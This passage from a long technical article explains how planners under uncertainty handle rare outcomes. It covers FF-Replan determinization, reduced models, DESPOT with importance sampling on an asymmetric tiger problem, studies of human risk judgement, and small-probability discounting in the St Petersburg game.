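| Exploding blocks | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Two routes, one with spare tires | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky moves | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Air travel | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The first three problems have dead ends. In the exploding blocks problem, putting down a block may set off a charge that destroys the block or table beneath it. The safe method is to set off the charges on blocks that the final tower doesn't need, and then build. In the Tower of Hanoi problem, a planner can move two disks at once, but this is more likely to lead to a dead end.

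The single-outcome version had pruned these disasters, so it could not plan to avoid them. The all-outcomes version included them, but only as actions that FF could leave out of its plan. Neither version favored a safe plan over a dangerous one of the same length.

In the air travel problem, an action takes effect only after a further step, which usually does nothing. The single-outcome version of FF-Replan planned only for the most probable outcome of that step, in which nothing happens, so it found no way to reach the goal. But an agent can repeat the step until it works. With a 1 in 25 chance of success each time, the agent needs 25 attempts on average, and the chance of failing 100 times in a row is under 2%.

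Yoon and colleagues later tested both versions on the nine types of problem from the 2006 competition, which FF-Replan had not entered. On average, the all-outcomes version reached the goal in 77% of attempts, compared with 54% for the official winner, FPG, and 41% for the single-outcome version. The single-outcome version never reached the goal in three types of problem, which simulated driving, catching balls and scheduling data packets.

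The all-outcomes version often produced inefficient plans. When it succeeded at catching balls, it took 588 actions on average, compared with 20 for FPG. However, FPG succeeded less often and may have solved mainly the easier problems.

Yoon and colleagues found that the exploding blocks problems of 2006 were much easier than the one from 2004, and that FF-Replan had apparently just been lucky on some tire problems. They did not conclude that planners can ignore probability, and they suggested that organizers use a replanner to help design future problems and make sure that it does badly on some of them.

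### Problems in which chance matters

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, called problems that defeat this kind of planner *probabilistically interesting*. According to *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), an informal explanation of their work, such a problem must have more than one route to the goal, and the agent's actions must affect which route it takes. At some point, the agent must also be able to choose between two actions that may both lead to the goal but carry different risks of a dead end.

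Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after her ladder has fallen. She can call for help, and someone will certainly put the ladder back, or she can climb down without it, with a 40% chance of falling and breaking her neck. The single-outcome version plans only for the safe descent because it is more probable, while the all-outcomes version chooses the safe descent as if it could control the outcome. Both versions climb down without the ladder because that takes fewer steps than calling for help first.

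A third kind of determinization solves this problem. Like the all-outcomes version, it turns each outcome into a separate action, but it gives an outcome of probability p a cost of −log p. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the most probable single history. With natural logarithms, climbing has a cost of about 0.51 and calling for help has a cost of 0.

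This method can still fail when a good action has several good outcomes. Suppose a traveler can cross a bridge that collapses with probability 0.4, or take a ferry that lands at either of two harbors with equal probability. Both harbors have a safe road to her destination. The ferry always gets her there, but the most probable history crosses the bridge, because that history has a probability of 0.6 and each ferry history has a probability of only 0.5.

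*Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2017) discusses another of Little and Thiebaux's examples, the *triangle tireworld*, in which a car has to travel between two corners of a triangular road map. Each move may cause a flat tire, and the car can't continue until it gets a spare. Only one route has spares at every stop.

Suppose the direct road takes four moves and none of its three intermediate towns has a spare. The long route takes eight moves through seven towns that all have spares. If each move causes a flat with probability 0.4, the car reaches the goal by the direct road with probability 0.6³, or about 22%, since only a flat on the first three moves can strand it. On the long route it always arrives, after an average of 2.8 tire changes.

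A planner that prunes the flat-tire outcome compares a direct road of four moves with a long route of eight, and takes the direct road. If it gets a flat there, replanning can't help because no spare is available. If the planner instead keeps the flat and prunes the outcome in which the tire survives, the direct road ends at the first town in its model, so it takes the long route. This model is wrong about 60% of the moves, but the resulting policy always reaches the goal.

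In *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) tested both choices on ten triangle problems of increasing size, with 50 attempts at each. When the planner ignored the possibility of flat tires, it succeeded 30, 10 and 4 times on the three smallest problems and never on the others. Those three counts are close to what we would expect with a 0.4 chance of a flat and one, three and five towns without spares. When the planner assumed that every move caused a flat, it succeeded in all attempts on the first nine problems and in 28 on the tenth, where it ran out of time.

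Even here, the safe route isn't always better. The long route takes an average of 10.8 steps if changing a tire counts as one step. On the direct road, the car makes about 2.2 moves on average before it arrives or breaks down. If being stranded is as bad as losing L steps, the direct road is better when

2.2 + 0.78L < 10.8,

or when L is below about 11. A driver who can get a tow truck quickly should therefore risk the direct road. Neither determinization can give this answer, because each has discarded the probabilities needed to calculate it.

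### Allowing for a few surprises

Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) treat single-outcome planning as one case of a larger family of reduced models. They divide each action's outcomes into *primary* outcomes, which the model always includes, and *exceptions*, which it includes only a limited number of times. The parameter l is the largest number of primary outcomes any action may have, and k is the number of exceptions the planner prepares for in a single history. Single-outcome FF-Replan has l = 1 and k = 0.

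To keep track of exceptions, the model adds a counter j to each state, starting at k. Its transition model T′ is

- T′((s, j), a, (s′, j)) = T(s, a, s′) if j > 0 and s′ is a primary outcome;
- T′((s, j), a, (s′, j − 1)) = T(s, a, s′) if j > 0 and s′ is an exception;
- T′((s, 0), a, (s′, 0)) = T(s, a, s′) / P if s′ is a primary outcome,

where P is the total probability of the action's primary outcomes. All other transitions have probability zero. The planner therefore uses the true probabilities until it has allowed for k exceptions, and after that it considers only the primary outcomes. If the agent uses up its k exceptions while carrying out the plan, it makes a new plan that allows for k more.

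A plan of twenty steps, each with a primary outcome of probability 0.9 and an exception of probability 0.1, has 1,048,576 possible histories. If the planner allows at most k exceptions, then with k = 0 it considers one history, with a probability of 12%. With k = 1 it considers 21 histories with a total probability of 39%, and with k = 3 it considers 1,351 with a total of 87%.

Pineda and Zilberstein tested these models on a simulated racetrack with 34,897 states. The car has to reach the finish in as few moves as possible. It can change its speed by at most one unit in each direction per move, and it sometimes slips or accelerates in the wrong direction.

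With one outcome per action and no exceptions (l = 1, k = 0), planning took less than a thousandth of the time it took with the full model, but the car needed 19 to 35% more moves than with an optimal policy. Allowing one exception reduced this excess to less than 4%, and planning still took under 2% of the full model's time. With three exceptions, the excess was below 1%, but planning took about half as long as with the full model for one finish line and longer than with the full model for another. Planning can take longer than with the full model because the exception counter creates several copies of each state.

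Adding outcomes doesn't always improve a plan. With k = 0, planning with a second primary outcome for some actions reduced the expected number of moves to two of the finish lines but raised it from 23.8 to 24.1 for the third. An added outcome can make a plan worse when the model still leaves out another outcome that would have balanced it.

The all-outcomes version did much worse, more than doubling the number of moves on three other tracks. Even if the car doesn't try to accelerate, there is a small chance that it will speed up in any given direction, so the planner could plan never to accelerate and rely on these chance accelerations instead. These tracks have no dead ends, so they don't meet Little and Thiebaux's third condition. An agent on them will eventually reach the goal, but ignoring probability can make it take far longer.

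Choosing which outcomes to keep is difficult, because the most probable outcome is wrong for the triangle tireworld and the worst outcome is a poor choice on the racetrack. Pineda and Zilberstein therefore had a program try every single-outcome determinization on a small problem and use the best one on larger problems of the same type. The search took about two minutes at most. In the determinization selected for the tire problem, every move causes a flat. In the one selected for air travel, every step succeeds, even one with a 1 in 25 chance.

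On the exploding-blocks problems, the best single-outcome model succeeded on only three of ten. When the planner also allowed for three exceptions, it succeeded in 252 of 500 attempts, compared with 187 for single-outcome FF-Replan and 200 for the all-outcomes version. The small problem used for learning must also contain the same dangers as the large ones, because when the program chooses which outcomes to keep, it can't account for a hazard that appears only on longer routes.

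### A robot that stops to think in the street

FF-Replan can make a new plan whenever something unexpected happens. In the competitions, replanning took only computing time because the simulated world did not change until the planner's next action. A real agent may be in a dangerous place when it needs to replan.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's sidewalk robot has this problem. Its chance of sliding into the street is 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. If those chances apply to each stretch of sidewalk, the robot has a 65% chance of sliding at least once in ten stretches at high speed and an 18% chance at low speed. The robot can drive back onto the sidewalk, so the street isn't a dead end. But a planner that has pruned the slide has no action ready when one happens, so the robot has to replan in traffic.

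A planner that included the slide could decide when speed is worth the risk. Suppose driving fast saves ten seconds per stretch and a slide is as bad as losing C seconds. Driving fast adds 0.08 to the probability of a slide, so it is worthwhile only if 0.08C is less than 10, or C is less than 125. If a slide could get the robot run over, the robot should drive slowly.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein address this by using the full model where it could prevent such a situation and a single outcome everywhere else. The user describes which states are unsafe for replanning. The planner needs the extra outcomes in the states that lead to the unsafe ones, because once the robot is in the street, a more detailed model is too late to keep it out.

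To find these states, the program creates small sample problems using random walks, solves them, and estimates the probability of reaching an unsafe state. In the tests, the planner used the full model wherever this probability was at least 0.25 and the most probable outcome elsewhere.

This threshold could be too high for the sidewalk robot. One fast stretch carries a 10% chance of a slide, so if the estimate covered only that stretch, the planner would prune the slide. Over three fast stretches, the chance of at least one slide is 27%, which is enough to trigger the full model. The threshold also treats all unsafe states alike, although some places are much more dangerous to stop in than others.

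The tests used three domains, none of which was the sidewalk robot. One used data from a university campus to plan when electric cars should charge or sell electricity back to the grid, and the danger was that a car would not have enough charge when its owner left. The others were a racetrack with walls and potholes and a sailing problem with changing winds. The table gives the number of times an agent entered an unsafe state without a planned action, with the increase in cost over an optimal policy in parentheses. Both figures are averages of the average results for individual problems.

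| Domain | One outcome | Two outcomes | Full model near unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 16.0 (34%) | 8.5 (35%) | 0 (8%) |
| Racetrack | 23.6 (33%) | 7.0 (17%) | 6.1 (7%) |
| Sailing | 38.0 (68%) | 20.4 (34%) | 4.1 (4%) |

In every domain, using the full model selectively performed better on average than planning with a single outcome. Compared with using the full model everywhere, it reduced planning time by about 30% for electric cars, 97% on the racetrack and 86% for sailing. Planning with a single outcome reduced it by 40%, 99% and 91%.

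The advantage over the two-outcome planner was not consistent on the racetrack, where that planner entered fewer unsafe states unprepared on two of the six tracks. On one sailing course, the two-outcome planner entered unsafe states unprepared 33 times, compared with ten for the single-outcome planner and one for the selective planner. Keeping the outcomes that indicate danger therefore matters more than how many outcomes a planner keeps.

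This method still depends on the user's description of unsafe states. If the user forgets to include the street, the planner will treat it as a safe place to stop.

### Determinization after FF-Replan

After FF-Replan's success, competition organizers moved toward problems in which probability matters. The 2008 winner, RFF, still used FF, but it adds plans for states outside its current plan until the probability of reaching a state without a planned action falls below a threshold. This resembles ε-safe planning, except that RFF can replan if it reaches such a state. Pineda and Zilberstein tested RFF in 2019 with a threshold of 0.2. Other planners estimate an action's value by sampling its possible outcomes, as in the tiger problem below.

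Replanning is still used for problems that are too large to solve exactly. Schmalz's *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* describes state-of-the-art replanners as a very efficient way to get an imperfect plan and then improve it. However, they can't guarantee that the plan is optimal or that it will reach the goal. Schmalz proposes CoGNeRe, a replanner that uses methods from operations research to provide such guarantees.

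Determinization is therefore still useful in 2026, especially as a fast component of a planner that also considers probabilities. It is less clear how well it competes with the newest planners. Pineda and Zilberstein's 2019 results are encouraging, but they come from problems set in 2008, and the planner's success on them depended heavily on which outcomes it kept. Plain FF-Replan remains a sensible choice when failed actions do little harm and the agent can try again. It is a poor choice when a single unexpected outcome can make the goal unreachable, because the planner considers that outcome only after it has happened.

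## The asymmetric tiger problem: rare disasters that sampling misses

FF-Replan fixes in advance which outcomes of an action it will plan for. Many other planners leave this to chance. They simulate a limited number of possible futures, in which each outcome tends to come up as often as its probability implies, and take the action that does best on average. These planners have no threshold ε below which they ignore outcomes, but they still prune any outcome that never comes up in the simulations, because it can't affect their choice.

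An agent that runs K independent simulations will miss an outcome of probability p with probability (1 − p)^K. With 500 simulations, it will miss a 1% outcome less than 1% of the time, a 0.14% outcome about half the time, and a 0.001% outcome more than 99% of the time. Sampling therefore acts like a probability threshold at about 0.7/K, except that the cutoff is gradual.

### Planning from sampled scenarios

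A robot often doesn't know exactly what state the world is in, so it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and updates it with every observation. This planning problem is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The planner can search a tree that branches on every possible action and observation, but with |A| actions, |Z| observations and D steps, the tree has on the order of |A|^D·|Z|^D nodes.

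*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that searches a much smaller tree. It first draws K *scenarios*, each with a starting state drawn from the belief and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance outcome, so a sequence of actions has only one result in each scenario. The planner keeps every action but only the observations that occur in some scenario, which leaves about |A|^D·K nodes. With 9 actions, 16 observations and five steps, 500 scenarios reduce the tree from about 62 billion nodes to 30 million.

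Each scenario is a determinization, but DESPOT looks for a single policy that does well across all of them and doesn't take the scenario as an input. It therefore can't rely on good luck, as the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan does. It can still *overfit* by choosing an elaborate policy that happens to suit the K scenarios but does badly in others. DESPOT penalizes larger policies to discourage this, but the penalty can't account for a disaster that is missing from all K scenarios.

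### The tiger behind the right door

In the classic tiger problem, a tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and an agent can open a door or listen first. Luo, Bai and colleagues made the problem asymmetric in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*. The tiger is behind the right-hand door with probability only 0.01, but opening that door when the tiger is there carries a penalty of 10,000. The penalty for finding the tiger behind the left-hand door is 100, and opening a door without the tiger gives a reward of 10. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time.

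Opening the right door at once has an expected value of

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −90.1.

If a planner draws 32 scenarios, the chance that none has the tiger on the right is 0.99³², or about 72%. In that case, the planner values the right door at +10 and opens it. If one scenario has the tiger there, the estimate is (31 × 10 − 10,000)/32, or about −303. The average estimate over many sets is the true value, about −90, but no single set of 32 gives an estimate near it.

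The agent should listen first. The right door is worth opening only if the chance of a tiger behind it is below 10/10,010, about one in 1,000. One report that the tiger is on the left lowers this chance from 1% to 0.18%, but the expected value of opening the door is still −7.8. A second such report lowers the chance to 0.03%, and the expected value rises to 6.9.

Judging by these numbers, drawing more scenarios reduces the problem only slowly. With 500 scenarios, the planner's sample almost always includes the tiger at the start, so the planner listens. But after one report of a tiger on the left, a new set of 500 has a 41% chance of containing no tiger on the right, and the planner may open the door one report too early. In Luo and colleagues' tests, DESPOT scored −2.20 on average with 500 scenarios.

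DESPOT has a proven bound on how far a policy can fall short of its estimated value, but one very bad outcome makes the bound too loose to use here, as it does with the bound δR. The DESPOT bound includes a term proportional to the range of rewards divided by K. For this game, with K = 500 scenarios, that term exceeds 90 points even under the most favorable settings, while the best prize is 10.

### Drawing the disaster on purpose

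*Importance sampling* draws important cases more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Instead of the true probabilities p(s), the planner draws states with probabilities q(s), and gives each drawn state the weight

w(s) = p(s)/q(s).

If f(s) is the value of an action in state s, the estimate is the average of w(s)·f(s) over the samples. Its expected value is correct because the q in the weight cancels the q in the sampling: Σ q(s)·[p(s)/q(s)]·f(s) = Σ p(s)·f(s). The cancellation works only if q(s) is above zero wherever p(s)·f(s) is not zero.

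Luo and colleagues prove which q gives the least variable estimate of a policy's value:

q*(s) ∝ p(s)·√(E(s)² + Var(s)),

where E(s) is the mean total reward from state s and Var(s) is its variance. The variance matters because the planner has to estimate the value of a state by simulation, and needs more simulations where the results differ widely.

In the tiger problem, simulated returns had a mean of 4.36 and a variance of 7.34 with the tiger on the left, and a mean of −65.84 and a variance of about 567,000 with the tiger on the right. The square root of the squared mean plus the variance is 5.1 for the left and 756 for the right. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two positions, 0.99 and 0.01, gives 5.1 and 7.6, so the planner should sample the tiger on the right 60% of the time instead of 1%. Most of this increase comes from the variance, since using the means alone would raise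 the share to only 13%.

Each sample with the tiger on the right now has a weight of 0.01/0.60 = 1/60, and each sample with it on the left has a weight of 0.99/0.40 = 2.475. Suppose 19 of 32 samples have the tiger on the right. The estimate for opening that door is

(19 × (−10,000)/60 + 13 × 10 × 2.475)/32 ≈ −89,

close to the true −90.1. The chance that all 32 samples miss the tiger is less than one in a trillion.

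DESPOT came close to the optimal policy with 32 scenarios when it used importance sampling, but even 500 were not enough without it. Luo and colleagues tested two versions, one that divides by the number of samples and a *normalized* one that divides by the sum of the weights. The normalized version is slightly biased but often less variable. The table gives average scores on five tasks, with 100 scenarios for Pocman and 500 for the others.

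| Task | DESPOT | With importance sampling | Normalized version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric tiger | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Aircraft | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
| Demining | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| RockSample | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Pocman | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

In the demining task, a robot searches a 10 × 10 field in which each cell has a 5% chance of holding a mine. It earns 10 points for each correct report and loses 10 for each wrong one. If it steps on a mine, it loses 1,000 points and the task ends. The robot detects mines in neighboring cells with 90% accuracy. There are about 10⁴⁹ states, too many for Luo and colleagues to learn a weight for each, so they grouped states by the number of unreported mines and the distance to the nearest one. Their method scored higher because it led to fewer explosions.

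RockSample, a search for valuable rocks, has no rare disasters, and importance sampling made little difference there. Pocman, a version of Pac-Man in which the player can't see all the ghosts, shows that a sensible guess at q may not be enough. Luo and colleagues first made the simulated ghosts chase the player more often at every distance, which scored 317.02, no better than plain DESPOT. The learned version, which varied the increase with the ghost's distance, scored 326.92.

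They also tested the planner on a small self-driving vehicle among pedestrians. In one staged scene, a man walked toward a shop and then abruptly turned toward a garage. Plain DESPOT had drawn almost no scenarios in which he did this, so it accelerated and then needed an emergency stop. With importance sampling, the vehicle held its speed and slowed in time. In 15,000 simulated runs for each planner, importance sampling cut the collision rate to about a quarter of plain DESPOT's, though all the rates were below one in 1,000, so that ratio is based on few collisions. Raising the penalty for a collision hardly reduced the number of collisions, because the penalty can't affect the planner's choices when its scenarios don't contain the collision.

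### Both filters in the aircraft task

An aircraft crosses a grid of 18 rows and 30 columns, moving one column to the left at each step. It can fly straight with no penalty or move up or down a row for a penalty of 1 point. An obstacle in the leftmost column moves up with probability 0.25, down with probability 0.25, and otherwise stays where it is. The penalty for a collision is 1,000 points.

With five steps left, the aircraft and the obstacle can each move at most five rows, so together they can close a gap of at most ten. The planner can therefore exclude a collision as physically impossible if they are 11 or more rows apart. Luo and colleagues put the limit at ten, but a gap of exactly ten can close if both move toward each other at every step. If the aircraft flies straight, only the obstacle can close the gap, so a collision is impossible if they are six or more rows apart.

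For smaller gaps, the probability of a collision matters. Away from the edges of the grid, an aircraft that flies straight for five steps has a 25% chance of hitting the obstacle if they start in the same row, 1% if they start four rows apart, and 0.1% if they start five rows apart. The expected loss is about 10 points at four rows and about 1 point at five, compared with a 1-point penalty for a turn.

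The learned sampling weights follow this pattern. With five steps left, they are zero for gaps of ten or more rows, close to zero for four to nine, and higher for smaller gaps. Most samples therefore go to states where a collision is a real danger. The zeros need some care because an outcome with q = 0 can never be sampled. They are harmless here if the aircraft flies straight, since the dropped states have a value of exactly zero. But the normalized version rescales the remaining states, much as a reduced model does, so dropping safe states would make it overestimate the danger.

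The weights reflect how often a collision-avoiding planner still collides, so a near-zero weight at four rows means that this planner usually gets away in time, not that the danger there is negligible. A policy that flew straight on from there would face the 1% risk.

### How the planner learns what to look for

If the simulator contains no tiger behind the right door, no choice of q will draw one. Even a disaster that the simulator contains may be too rare to appear in the runs used to find the sampling weights. Luo and colleagues found theirs by running plain DESPOT 50,000 times on each simulated task. A disaster that occurs in one run out of 100,000 has a 61% chance of never appearing in that many runs, in which case the planner learns its weights from runs without it.

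The tiger got its large weight because the planner that produced the data sometimes opened the wrong door. A better planner would make that mistake less often, so its data would contain less evidence of the danger. Luo and colleagues suggested using each improved planner to collect data for the next set of weights, but they had not tested whether this settles on a good result. *LEADER*, a 2022 planner for driving, built on their method by learning which behaviors of other road users to sample more often.

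Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, examine the "curse of circularity", in which finding a good decision requires a good sampler, but building that sampler requires knowing the good decision. One remedy is to alternate between improving the decision a little and adjusting the sampler to it. Lam and Meesena show that this can fail when the search starts from a risky decision. The rare event is much more common under such a decision, so the search either overshoots with a huge correction or takes steps so small that it hardly moves. They recommend starting from an overly cautious decision and relaxing it gradually. In their example, the search also needed importance sampling or a similar technique, because plain sampling took 10,000 times as many samples per step to be equally stable.

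*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two importance sampling methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random testing had found none. Finding a failure doesn't show how often it happens. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate how often language models produce rare outputs. They train a second model to produce the rare event more often, then weight its outputs to correct for the increase. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion.

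Some planners instead give bad outcomes more weight. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, judge an action by its average cost in the worst fraction α of the states the agent might be in. With α = 5%, opening the right door at the start has a cost of 1,992, compared with 90.1 when averaged over all states. Opening it looks profitable only when the chance of a tiger behind it is below one in 20,000, which takes four consecutive reports that the tiger is on the left instead of two.

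But the planner must calculate this cost from sampled states. If none of them has the tiger on the right, even the worst 5% are safe, and the door again appears to earn 10. The error is now 2,002 points, compared with 100 for the ordinary average. This is the largest error that Pariente and Indelman's bound allows when 1% of the probability is missing. A cautious planner therefore depends even more than an ordinary one on a sample that includes the disaster. An earlier method, in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026), applies the same kind of caution to future beliefs. It reduced the worst losses in tests, but the factor of 1/α in its error bound compounds at every step.

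The simulator may also have the probabilities wrong. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes a sampling planner for this case. In two test problems with inaccurate models, it had far fewer catastrophic failures than an ordinary sampling planner. Such a planner plans for a range of possible models, so it can allow for a tiger that is more common than expected, but at least one of those models must include the possibility that the tiger is behind the right door.

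### Do people draw the tiger?

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, propose that people also decide by imagining a few outcomes, and that they imagine extreme ones disproportionately often, with good reason. In their example, someone plays Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, where surviving is worth 1 and dying −10⁹. A person who imagined outcomes at their true frequencies would have to imagine 51 to have a 99.99% chance of thinking of death. For a disaster with a probability of one in a million, they would need almost 700,000 for even a 50% chance.

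In their model, *utility-weighted sampling*, an outcome comes to mind with a probability proportional to p(o)·|u(o)|, its true probability times the size of its gain or loss. A player then almost always needs to imagine only one outcome to reject Russian roulette. However, the player's estimate of the game's value is biased. With one sample, the player values the game at −10⁹, six times worse than its true expected value, but still makes the right choice.

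When someone compares two actions, the model weights each event by how much its value differs between them. The commuter would therefore often imagine falling on the steps but would never imagine being struck by lightning, because it threatens both routes equally.

Lieder and colleagues analyzed 78 people's estimates of how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015. The more extreme an event was, the more people tended to overestimate how common it was (rank correlation 0.46). They greatly overestimated murder, while their estimates of how many people had moved house were about half the true number. But they didn't overestimate serious injury or illness, which they rated as very extreme. News coverage could also explain part of the result, because murders get more attention than house moves.

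Other experiments seem to show the opposite bias. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among students who read the probabilities, 64% chose the certain loss. Others had to learn the odds by pressing buttons that drew outcomes at random, as often as they liked, and only 28% of them chose the certain loss.

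Across the six problems, the students who learned by experience typically drew only 15 outcomes per problem, about seven for each option. An event with a 10% chance on each draw fails to appear in seven draws 48% of the time. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all twelve students who had drawn the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the thirteen who had drawn it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also predicted choices better than earlier ones, which further reduces the influence of rare events.

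Small samples don't fully explain why people underweight rare losses. Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, gave people repeated choices between losing 3 points for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20, and showed them the results of both options every time. People overestimated the chance of the large loss but still mostly took the gamble. The researchers argue that most participants thought they could predict when the loss would come and planned to take the safe option just then. On this account, participants took the gamble because they had the wrong model of when the loss occurred, not because they had pruned it.

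In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested how the rarity and extremity of an outcome together affect choice. People took a gamble with a rare bad outcome 91% of the time when that outcome was not extreme. They took such a gamble 79% of the time when the rare outcome, a 10% chance of losing 40 points, was also the worst in the experiment. The extreme loss made people more careful, but most still chose as if it were less likely than it was.

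A model in which people recall only three past outcomes, with a small boost for extreme ones, reproduced this pattern. Without the boost, three draws miss a 10% outcome 73% of the time, about as often as 32 scenarios miss the tiger. The boost works like importance sampling, but in this experiment it was too weak to make up for the small sample. It might be stronger for outcomes worse than losing 40 points, as Lieder and colleagues' model predicts, since the weight of an outcome in that model grows with its stakes.

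## The St Petersburg game: a threshold below which probabilities count as zero

Lieder and colleagues' rule of weighting each outcome by its probability times its stakes works only if those products add up to a finite total. In the *St Petersburg game*, a gambling puzzle from the early eighteenth century, they don't. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands on heads, then pays the player 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. Heads on the first flip pays $2, heads on the second $4, and heads on the third $8. The game ends on flip n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each possible length adds

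2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1

dollar to the expected value. There is no longest possible game, so the expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

An agent who maximizes expected money should therefore pay any price to play. She would also have to value the game above every sum it can pay, although each play ends with one of those sums. But three players in four win $4 or less, and someone who paid a million dollars would get it back only if the first 19 flips came up tails, a chance of 1 in 524,288. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed a version of the game in 1713, wrote that no sensible person would give even 20 coins for it. This history comes from Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), a doctoral thesis on how agents should treat such chances.

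Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. If the utility of a prize is its logarithm to base 2, the expected utility of a play is Σ n/2ⁿ = 2, the same as $4 for certain. But raising the prizes to 2^(2ⁿ) dollars makes the sum infinite again, and the economist Karl Menger showed that such a game exists for any utility scale without an upper limit. A limit on utility would prevent this, but Nicolaus instead wanted to ignore very small probabilities. He wrote that cases with such probabilities "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expected value.

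The French naturalist Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. The longest game that counts is thirteen flips, which has a probability of 1 in 8,192, because a game of fourteen has a probability of only 1 in 16,384. Thirteen possible lengths remain, each adding $1, so the game is worth $13. Scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one raises this value by less than a cent.

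Jensen and Andersen could defend their cutoff as an approximation, but the prizes discarded in the St Petersburg game have an infinite expected value. Someone who won't pay more than $13 to play therefore has to argue that it is rational to ignore those prizes.

### Outcomes, states and tails

There are several ways to ignore small probabilities, and they can give different results. In Kosonen's example, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and an agent can take one of two free tickets.

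| Number drawn | Probability | Ticket A | Ticket B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 0.49 | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | 0.01 | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | 0.01 | $100 | $100 |
| 52 to 100 | 0.49 | $0 | $0 |

Let utility equal money, and let ε be 0.03, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple.

*Outcome discounting* drops every outcome of an action whose probability is below ε and scales up the rest. The value of action a is

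V(a) = Σ p(o | a)·u(o) / Σ p(o | a),

where both sums run over the outcomes o with p(o | a) ≥ ε. Ticket A pays $100 with probability 0.01 and ticket B with probability 0.02, so the agent ignores the $100 prize on both. A is then worth 0.50 × 10/0.99 = $5.05 and B is worth 0.49 × 10/0.98 = $5.00.

*State discounting* drops improbable states, where a state is a fact that the agent's choice doesn't affect, such as the number drawn. The value is

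V(a) = Σ p(s)·u(a, s) / Σ p(s),

with both sums over the states s for which p(s) ≥ ε. Numbers belong to the same state if they make no difference to what either ticket pays, so the states are the four rows of the table. The agent drops the rows for 50 and 51. On the rows that remain the tickets pay the same, and each is worth $5.00.

*Tail discounting* ranks an action's outcomes from worst to best, cuts off a total probability of ε at each end, and averages what is left. An outcome that straddles the cut loses only part of its probability. If Q(x) is the utility at rank x, where x runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best,

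V(a) = 1/(1 − 2ε) × ∫ Q(x) dx, from x = ε to x = 1 − ε.

Statisticians call this a trimmed mean. The upper cut on ticket A removes the 0.01 chance of $100 and lowers the chance of $10 by 0.02. On ticket B, it removes the 0.02 chance of $100 and lowers the chance of $10 by 0.01. Both tickets keep a 0.48 chance of $10 out of a remaining total probability of 0.94, so each is worth $5.11.

| Method | Ticket A | Ticket B |
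|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $6.00 | $6.90 |
| Outcome discounting | $5.05 | $5.00 |
| State discounting | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Tail discounting | $5.11 | $5.11 |

Kosonen lets the agent break ties by ordinary expected utility, so the agent chooses ticket B under both state and tail discounting. Under outcome discounting, the agent chooses ticket A, which never pays more than B and pays $90 less on number 50.

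With Buffon's threshold, outcome and state discounting both value the St Petersburg game at $13. Tail discounting values it at about $13.36. Games longer than fourteen flips have a total probability of 1 in 16,384, so the cut at the top removes all of them but only part of the fourteen-flip prize.

### Permission and requirement

The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that an agent may ignore sufficiently small probabilities but doesn't have to. He reasoned that deciding is a practical activity, and that no practical activity can require infinite precision. A carpenter, for example, cuts a shelf to within a millimeter or so, and the right tolerance depends on the job. Smith likewise doesn't defend one threshold for every decision, and he thinks a threshold may be inappropriate when an action has only finitely many outcomes.

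He was partly concerned with the *Pasadena game*, a variant in which the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars if n is odd and pays that amount if n is even. The contributions to the expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Their sum approaches about 0.69 in this order, but reordering them can make it approach any number, so the game has no definite expected value. With Buffon's threshold, only thirteen terms remain, and they add up to about 0.73 in any order.

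One weakness of the carpentry analogy is that a millimeter's error in a shelf has little effect, whereas the ignored part of the St Petersburg game is worth infinitely more than the part that counts. Smith's supporters can answer that this is true of any tolerance, however fine, so a theory that doesn't let agents ignore anything in this game requires infinite precision after all.

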